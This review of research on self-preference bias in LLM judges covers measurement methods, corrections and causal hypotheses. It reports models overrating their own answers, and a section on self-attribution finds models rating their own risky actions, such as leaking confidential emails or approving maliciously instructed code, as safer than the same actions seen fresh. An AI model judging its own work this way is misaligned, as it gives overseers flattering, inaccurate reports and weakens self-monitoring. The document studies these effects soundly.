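Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference. To separate self-preference from a judge's general habits, they fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors adds to a result. Leaving out an adjustment for the criterion being scored, it is

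judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + error

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency, β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones, and γ is its self-preference. A judge that keeps its scores within a narrow range has a low β. Suppose *a* is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate the judge's own answer and an unrelated model's answer both at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

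Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and judged the answers. Three trained raters also scored each answer on criteria such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good answers from other models, especially for faithfulness. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families.

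These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But when strong models score this close together, a difference of 0.02 can change which one ranks higher.

The method depends on the human scores being accurate. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so much of that agreement could have happened by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement averaged only 0.28 out of 1.

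Random errors in the human scores can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose such a judge writes answers that are truly 0.2 better than its rivals' and scores them 0.2 higher. If noise in the human scores lowers their estimated regression coefficient, β, from 1 to 0.5, only 0.1 of the difference is attributed to quality, and the other 0.1 is counted as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from LLM judges in another model family. This makes rater noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the LLM judges share.

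### Deserved and harmful self-preference

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers don't need anyone to rate the quality of the responses. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). They looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

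If the judge picks its own correct answer, its preference is deserved, or "legitimate" in the researchers' term. If it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, the preference is harmful. The two measures are

deserved share = P(own answer is correct | judge picks its own answer)

harmful rate = P(judge picks its own answer | own answer is wrong)

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had both a high deserved share (97%) and a high harmful rate (86%). Both can be high because a strong model is rarely the one in error. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 such cases, and picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Its deserved share is 88 out of the 96 times it picked its own answer, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

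More accurate models generally had a higher deserved share. They also tended to have a higher harmful rate, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. The researchers concluded that most self-preference in strong models is deserved, but that these models are also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers when those answers are wrong.

Answer keys avoid the noise of human ratings, but they cover only tasks with definite solutions and don't distinguish between two correct answers that differ in clarity. A high harmful rate also doesn't show that authorship affects the judgment, because a model that made a mistake in solving a problem may make the same mistake in checking someone else's solution.

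### Questions the judge got wrong

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges pick their own wrong answers because of self-preference. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the judge answered 12 and may pick 12 again when comparing the two. The researchers replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. If the judge is just as likely to pick the other model's wrong answer, self-preference doesn't explain its mistake.

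Let s(own) be the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer over the correct one, and s(other) the probability that it picks the other model's wrong answer over the same correct one. Then

corrected self-preference = average of [s(own) − s(other)]

If several other models also got the question wrong, s(other) is the average of their scores. For tasks without an answer key, a "wrong" answer is one that other LLM judges considered worse than the answer it was compared with.

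The researchers applied this test to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams, covering 37,448 comparisons. The corrected figure was on average 89.6% smaller than the original harmful rate, so they say the correction could reduce measurement error by that much. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

The table averages the results for individual judges, in percentage points. The last row covers two sets of news articles, each with the same two judges.

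| Task | Harmful rate | Corrected | Results at or below zero | Highest corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39 | 2 | 7 of 11 | Qwen2.5-72B, 20 |
| MBPP+ | 33 | 4 | 3 of 11 | Qwen2.5-72B, 10 |
| MMLU | 49 | 7 | 2 of 11 | Llama 3.3 70B, 23 |
| Translation | 32 | 5 | 0 of 3 | Gemma 2 9B, 8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 35 | 11 | 0 of 3 | Gemma 2 9B, 12 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 33 | −3 | 2 of 3 | Llama 4 Scout, 7 |
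| News summaries | 48 | −21 | 4 of 4 | GPT-4, −18 |

The share of apparent bias that remains averages about a tenth, but it varies widely between judges. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's bias fell from 62.0 to 19.3 points, so nearly a third remained. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 18.7 to −12.6, a reduction of 167%. Reductions of more than 100% raise the average reduction and obscure the bias that remains in other judges.

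The correction also reverses the conclusion that larger models have less self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had published for AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct judge | Picks its own worse answer | Corrected self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
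| 7B | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model picked its own worse answers about half the time, as it would by guessing, and did the same with other models' worse answers. Its DBG score of 41.7 therefore probably reflects an inability to judge. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes specifically favoured their own answers. Corrected self-preference also rose with size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B.

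A formula in the same study explains how a DBG score can be high without self-preference. Let *p* be the share of comparisons that the judge's answers deserve to win, *h* the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and *d* the rate at which it picks its own when that answer is better. Then

judge's win rate for itself − deserved win rate = (1 − *p*) × *h* − *p* × (1 − *d*)

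The harmful rate *h* counts heavily in a weak model's total because the model loses most comparisons, and guessing alone is enough to make *h* 50%. Even a high *h* barely affects the total for a strong model, which loses few comparisons.

The correction matches answers only by whether they lost to the same opponent, so one losing answer may be much better than another. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. The judges' overall win rates correlated closely (0.85) with those of the comparison models, and using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own gave similar but less precise results.

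The results for news summaries still look suspicious. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked other models' worse summaries about 20 points more often than their own worse ones. The other summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in GPT-4's case, and may have been better. The reference judge, GPT-5.2, is also from the same family as the judges under test. If it favours GPT summaries, it would have marked them as worse only when they were especially poor, and the correction would underestimate self-preference.

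Some of the surviving results also rest on few questions. The 20-point figure for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 comes from only 20 questions. A judge whose corrected score is zero can still do harm, because it may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one half the time. A score of zero shows only that it would pick other models' wrong answers just as often.

The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had a lower harmful rate when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after the correction, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

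### Giving the same answer to different judges

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without being told who wrote them. The main measure is

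Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The bias is D = (1/7)Σr(outside) − r(own), where r(outside) is the rank each of the seven outside judges gives an answer, r(own) is the rank given by the model that wrote it, and 1 is the best rank. If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. The method assumes that the outside judges' average is a fair ranking.

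The researchers also compared scores on a scale from 0 to 5, subtracting the outside judges' average score for an answer from the score given by the model that wrote it. The average ranks in the table combine the rank bias with the share of rival answers that each judge placed below its own.

| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Outside rank | Answer Rank Bias | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
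| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Scores and ranks can give different results, however. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did but ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers, so it must have judged the others even more strictly.

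The sizes of the rank biases are harder to compare. The outside judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed one place, which may be why it seems only moderate. The average bias across judges is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. After correcting for this, judges raised their own answers by about 1.07 places on average.

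The Qwen judges' results are the weakest part of the evidence, although the researchers stress that even these judges, whose answers ranked lowest, favoured themselves. A judge that struggles to tell answers apart will rank them all closer to the middle rank of 4.5. For Qwen3.8 27B, whose answers the outside judges ranked 7.0 on average, this alone could produce a bias of +0.32. The same error would push the top models' answers down, so it can't explain the large positive results for the GPT judges or for Claude Opus 5.

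The bias remained when the judges had no scoring criteria (+1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions). It also remained when they could see which model wrote each answer (+1.15 places, compared with +1.24 without names on the same 200 questions). In a second test, on simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at +0.53 to +0.62 places. The researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions, so they cannot yet rule out that a model is sometimes right about its own answer when the outside judges are wrong.

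### Human labels and control judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, combined human labels with control judges. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair of related models, the measure is

self-preference = (J − H) − (C − H)

J is how often the judge prefers the related model's answers, H is how often people do, and C is the average for six unrelated judges. If J is 60%, H is 48% and C is 52%, the judge prefers those answers 12 points more often than people do, and the unrelated judges prefer them 4 points more often. The judge's self-preference is the difference, 8 points.

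If all the judges are scored on the same comparisons, H cancels out and the measure reduces to J − C. The human labels show whether LLM judges in general overrate a model's answers, but they don't change the self-preference figure, which depends on the control judges.

In only two of the twelve combinations did a model judge its own answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. In the other ten, the judge was a different model from the same family as the writer. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11.0 points, the largest result, but GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 7.0. On average, the effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety, where annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie.

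A consensus of judges can be a poor reference. In the same data, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, corrected for chance). In 8.9% of cases, all five gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. In most of these cases, the judges picked a winner and the annotator saw a tie. Some of these disagreements may be due to human error, since only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

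A bias shared by a panel of judges can hide a judge's self-preference or make a fair judge appear to favour itself. Ten of the twelve judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did. If a judge writes long answers and overrates them for their length, a panel that also favours length will overrate them too, and subtracting the panel's scores will remove the bias from the result. If the judge writes short answers and scores them fairly, the same panel will underrate them, and the judge will appear to favour itself.

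### Where the results agree and conflict

Most of the evidence points to some self-preference in GPT models, whether measured against human scores, control judges or outside judges. The exception is the doubtful result on news summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions, so the task may explain part of the difference. The bias is absent in two of the oldest Claude models but present in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

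Llama's results are the least consistent. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, but it had the highest corrected score on MMLU, at 23 points. The MMLU figure covers only questions the model got wrong, while the comparisons cover all its answers to everyday requests. A model could overrate its wrong answers and underrate its right ones, and the two errors would partly cancel in an overall average.

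These studies measure self-preference in score points, percentages and rank places, so no single figure describes its size. After the correction for questions the judge got wrong, it averaged 2 to 11 points on five of the seven tasks in the table and was negative on the other two. So far, that correction has been applied mostly to models from 2024 or earlier. The medical study tested the newest models without the correction and found the bias in every judge.

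Researchers could run a similar check on the medical rankings, because every judge ranked all eight answers. For each judge, they could find questions where the outside judges ranked its answer and another model's about equally, and see which one the judge placed higher. A judge that struggles to tell answers apart but doesn't favor its own would place its own higher about half the time.

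## Why judges favour their own answers

A judge might favour its own answer because it recognises the text as its own. It might also favour any text that resembles what it would have written, or raise the score because the prompt says or implies that the answer is its own. If recognition is the cause, the bias should disappear when the judge can't tell its own answers from others'. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should favour another model's answer just as much when it finds that answer equally predictable. If a belief about authorship is the cause, a false label about who wrote the answer should change the score.

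### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that self-preference depends on self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise articles from two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which it preferred.

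The table gives the model's average confidence in its own summary on each question, where 0.5 is chance. The last three rows show models that the researchers fine-tuned on 500 articles.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
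| GPT-3.5, trained on XSUM to recognise its summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on XSUM to recognise its summaries | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on CNN to pick the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries and favoured them most. Quality explains only part of that preference, because human annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's just 57% of the time and over Llama's 63% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries, it also came to prefer them, even on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Across the trained versions, self-preference increased almost linearly with self-recognition.

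To check that this wasn't a side effect of fine-tuning, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more words or more vowels. These versions fell on the same line, which they took as support for their hypothesis. But the last row of the table suggests another explanation. Learning to compare lengths can't have taught GPT-3.5 that its own summaries were someone else's. More likely, it kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was, and its own were usually shorter. Both questions present the same two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2", so a habit like this changes both scores at once. Training a model to pick its own summary could create a similar habit, and the result would then be weak evidence about why a judge without that training favours itself.

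Preference could also influence recognition, if a model identifies whichever summary it prefers as its own. Before training, Llama 2 recognised its XSUM summaries no better than chance, yet its confidence that it had written a summary correlated closely with its preference for that summary (rank correlation 0.73). The researchers ruled out one version of this objection, that training had made the models' summaries better and so easier to recognise. But they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference.

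Judges find it harder to recognise their own answers when they see one answer at a time. In that test, only GPT-4 showed any ability to tell its own summaries from others', and it almost never said that a summary was its own. If recognition drives self-preference, the bias should be weaker when judges score answers separately.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) later found a similar link on other tasks. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, the correlation between claiming the answer and preferring it was 0.63. But much of that preference may not be self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues corrected results from this experiment for questions the judge got wrong, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own answers, by 6 to 8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B disfavoured theirs.

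A judge can also favour its own answers without recognising them. A reader made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment on a summary that shares the first study's title, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. To grade an answer, a judge has to work out its own answer and compare the two. Two attempts by the same model are more likely to match than attempts by different models, just as a person who takes a test twice tends to repeat the same answers.

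### Preferring predictable text

The main rival to the recognition hypothesis is that judges favour text they find predictable. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As a model reads, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the reply's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model. They may be less predictable to a different model.

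Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They first measured the bias of eight judges. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight. In one conversation, where a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer while people preferred GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 had just given the list, while GPT-4 had first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user.

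The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. These four favoured a predictable answer about equally whether or not they had written it, so authorship seemed to make no difference once perplexity was taken into account.

The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers couldn't get perplexity values for them, so the evidence about the cause of the bias excludes the judge with the largest bias. One of the four judges that fit the pattern, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers overall, so favouring predictable text doesn't always produce self-preference. The researchers also compared existing answers, so they can't separate the effect of predictability from the effects of features that tend to accompany it, such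 as a conventional structure. They could have tested the effect of predictability more directly by rewording answers to change their perplexity while keeping the content the same.

Familiarity offers a simple explanation for why judges also favour models related to them. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models caption images and score one another's captions. All twelve favoured their own captions, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured those of other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that related models favour each other because they share components and training data, which could make their captions predictable to one another, but they did not test this. Recognition could produce the same result if a judge mistakes a related model's text for its own. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries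 from GPT-4's.

### Testing both explanations on checklists

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations on judges that graded answers against a checklist. Twelve models from five families answered the prompts and judged all the answers. Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval uses instructions such as "no commas", and each LiveCodeBench criterion is a test that code must pass. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has medical conversations with criteria written by people, and its reference verdicts were majority votes of five judges.

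The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as met. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 38% (128 of 337) of the tests its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code, so its ratio was about 20. GPT OSS 120B had a ratio of 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, and Qwen3 235B had 0.8. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, though most were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

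A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers looked at the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude's. The difficulty of the tests is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but GPT-5 may have misread a problem in the same way when it wrote the code and when it judged it.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself an advantage of about 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, while both Llama models were stricter with their own failures than with other models'. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they used a checklist. The researchers suggest that a judge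 can more easily identify its own answer when it has another for comparison, which would fit the recognition hypothesis.

Pombal and colleagues tested the two explanations directly on the nine judges with open weights. If perplexity alone explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among answers the judge found about equally predictable. If recognition mattered, the ratio should be higher for answers the judge identified as its own when asked. The first column of figures gives the simple average of the nine judges' ratios for comparison.

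| Benchmark | Average ratio | Most predictable quarter of answers | Own answers recognised | Own answers not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

LiveCodeBench is the only benchmark with much bias to explain. Its ratio of 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of answers is evidence against perplexity as the whole explanation, though perplexity may still be part of it. The average of 1.79 can't settle this because it depends heavily on GPT OSS 120B and falls to 1.27 without that model. The less predictable quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to help. On HealthBench, the nine judges showed almost no self-preference on average, so the 1.03 there is little evidence about the cause.

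The large difference between recognised and unrecognised code fits the recognition hypothesis well. But a judge may have claimed code as its own because it mistakenly thought the code was correct. The figures also combine nine judges, and those that claim most of their answers count more towards the recognised group.

Length may matter too. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.3 for the longest, possibly because errors are harder to find in long code. If judges also recognise their longer answers more easily, length could explain part of the apparent effect of recognition. The tests of perplexity and recognition didn't include GPT-5 or the Claude models, so the cause of GPT-5's very large bias remains unknown.

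### Being told who wrote the answer

Researchers can change only an answer's label to separate the effect of a judge believing it wrote the answer from the effect of the text. Panickssery and colleagues tried this by labelling each summary with a model's name. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with the names swapped, so it preferred the other summary when that one was labelled as GPT-4's. On CNN/DailyMail its preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's hardly changed on either dataset. Because the labels named the models, GPT-4 may have favoured the GPT-4 label for that model's reputation, as any other judge might.

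Chae and colleagues avoided that problem by using labels that didn't name any model. They also removed writing style as a clue. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The judges scored these selections, so they never saw a sentence that any of the models had written. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

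Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but this mostly reflected differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher on the 7-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Individual judges still varied considerably, so some may have favoured themselves even though the average was near zero.

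The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each one as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points over the other label. The selection's actual source had almost no effect (0.02 points).

All ten judges scored answers higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled answers, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under "other model". Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, though by less under "own". Without the unlabelled scores, GPT-5.5 would have seemed to raise scores for answers labelled as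 its own, when it only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

The effect also appeared with ordinary text. When the judges scored 90 research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain these results, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them without labels. The label results support this argument, since a label can't change how predictable the elements themselves are. The results without labels are weaker evidence, because a judge's own selections may not have been more predictable to it than the rest. The models hadn't written the sentences, and the researchers didn't measure perplexity.

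### Rating an action the model has just taken

A model can also infer that it wrote something from where the text appears, because a chat alternates between the user's turns and the model's own. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, researchers forced models to click a phishing link and then asked them how risky that was. The models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged the same action in isolation.

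Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect on programming and computer use. They asked models to rate the same piece of code or action when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation and when it appeared in the model's own turn. In the second setting, the model rated it either immediately or in its next turn. Only the position changed, so a higher rating in the second setting couldn't come from better work, writing style or a mistake the model would overlook wherever it appeared.

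When models rated their own code in a new conversation, a working solution got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model rated the code in the same turn it wrote it, because ratings rose most for faulty code. In one test with code that followed hidden malicious instructions, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared in their own turn. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak 0 out of 10 for risk after rating the same leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation.

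The effect was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers put work by another model or a person in the model's turn. This suggests that the effect depends on the text as well as its position, perhaps because the model recognises its own work. Testing a model only on prepared examples that it didn't write would therefore miss much of the bias.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, which seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' results. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A model can partly check whether code works, but the originality of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the score. The two teams also used different models, and neither has tested its labels on the other's task.

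### Which causes would affect a self-prediction

In most studies of self-preference, the judge isn't told who wrote the answers. But when a model predicts its score just after answering, the answer appears in its own previous turn, which identifies it as the author. Some causes of self-preference would therefore matter more for self-prediction than for ordinary judging, and others would matter less.

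| Possible cause | Could affect a judge that isn't told who wrote the answer | Could distort a prediction made just after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own text | Yes | Little, since the conversation already shows who wrote it |
| Preferring predictable text | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating its own mistake | Yes | Yes |
| A label naming the author | No | Only if the prompt includes one |
| The answer being in the model's own turn | No | Yes |

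The last row applies to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its answer and its marks in the same turn. If Qwen has the same bias as Khullar and colleagues' models, it would overrate its weak answers most. GPT-5.4 saw those answers as another model's work, so the bias wouldn't raise its marks. The bias could have contributed to the 8 that Qwen gave its wrong answer about the AK-47, unless 8 was its usual mark. However, Khullar and colleagues tested larger models trained as assistants, and a small base model like Qwen may behave differently.

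A preference for predictable text could also raise the marks, since Qwen had just generated every word of the answer, while GPT-5.4 would probably assign some of those words a lower probability. A model asked to predict a particular judge's score could, in principle, allow for differences between the judge's preferences and its own, but Zhang and colleagues' prompt didn't mention a judge.

A model that predicts its score before answering has no text yet to recognise or find predictable, so these causes can't affect its prediction in the same way. The model could still be too optimistic about itself in general, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they asked models about "you" instead of about AI agents.

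Researchers could measure these effects by having Qwen predict GPT-5.4's marks for the same answer twice, once with the answer in Qwen's own turn and once with it in a user's message in a new conversation. A higher prediction in the first case would show the effect of position. They could then have Qwen predict the marks, again in a new conversation, for another model's answers that GPT-5.4 had scored the same as Qwen's. If Qwen still predicted higher marks for its own answers, the cause would have to be something in the text, such as its predictability or a mistake that Qwen can't detect.

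## What self-prediction shows about self-preference

How well a model predicts a judge's scores doesn't by itself show whether it favours its own work, because prediction error and self-preference are measured by comparing different numbers. The studies described so far don't compare the two measures, so the comparison below is original analysis, and the scores in its examples are invented.

### Four numbers for one answer

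Suppose a model writes a cover letter for a job applicant. It predicts the score an external judge will give the letter (P) and rates the letter itself (R). The judge then gives its actual score (E), and a group of people provide a reference score (Q), used as a proxy for the score the letter deserves.

The model's prediction error is P − E. Self-preference depends on R and Q instead. It also requires a rival's letter, because a lenient model may overrate everything it reads:

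self-preference = (R − Q for the model's own letter) − (R − Q for the rival's letter)

The table shows three cases in which both letters deserve a 6.

| Case | Letter | Prediction (P) | Self-rating or rating of rival (R) | Judge's score (E) | Reference (Q) | Prediction error | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | Rival's | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | |
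| 2 | Own | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | Rival's | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | +2 | |
| 3 | Own | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | Rival's | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | |

In case 1, the model rates its own letter higher than the other one but predicts that the judge won't. Its predictions are perfect, and its self-preference is 2 points. In case 2, the model rates both letters fairly but predicts higher scores than the judge gives. Its predictions are poor, and it has no self-preference. In case 3, the model is also the judge, so R and E are the same number. It correctly predicts that it will give its own letter an 8, but that score is 2 points too high.

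Llama 3.3 70B was in a similar position to the model in case 3 when it predicted the grades it would give its own answers, and it was often wrong. How accurately it predicted those grades doesn't show whether they were fair.

The four numbers are still connected, because the prediction error is the sum of three gaps:

P − E = (P − R) + (R − Q) + (Q − E)

The first gap is the score the model expects from the judge minus the score it would give itself. The second is how much the model overrates its own answer, and the third is how harsh the judge is. Self-preference can directly raise only the second gap, and the other two can cancel it out. The gaps are −2, +2 and 0 in case 1, and 0, +2 and −2 in case 3.

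Zhang and colleagues' prompt didn't mention a judge, so P and R were the same number in their experiment and the first gap was zero. The error therefore combined how much the model overrated its answer with how harshly the judge graded it. Ashley and colleagues asked their models about a judge, so a model could have predicted a different grade from the one it would have given itself. Neither study included the rival's answer or the human reference score needed to calculate self-preference.

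### Does expecting too high a score show self-preference?

Qwen3-4B-Base gave its wrong answer about the AK-47 an 8, while the judge, GPT-5.4, gave it a 1 for correctness. This gap would show that Qwen favoured its own work if the 8 were Qwen's own assessment, the judge's 1 were fair, and Qwen would have scored the same mistake lower in another model's answer.

The first two are reasonable here. The prompt asked for Qwen's evaluation, and the answer was factually wrong. There is also some reason to suspect favouritism, since other models described themselves flatteringly when asked about "you" and rated faulty code more highly when it appeared in their own turn. But Qwen scored only its own answers, so we don't know how it would have scored another model's.

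Judges often overrate answers they didn't write. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models check answers that three other models had written for 21 tasks. On average, each judge marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than actually were. Qwen may also overrate answers it didn't write, in which case it would have given the rival's wrong answer an 8 as well.

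It is also harder to assume that the judge's score is fair when an answer has no clear factual error. The same prediction can look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on how harsh the judge is.

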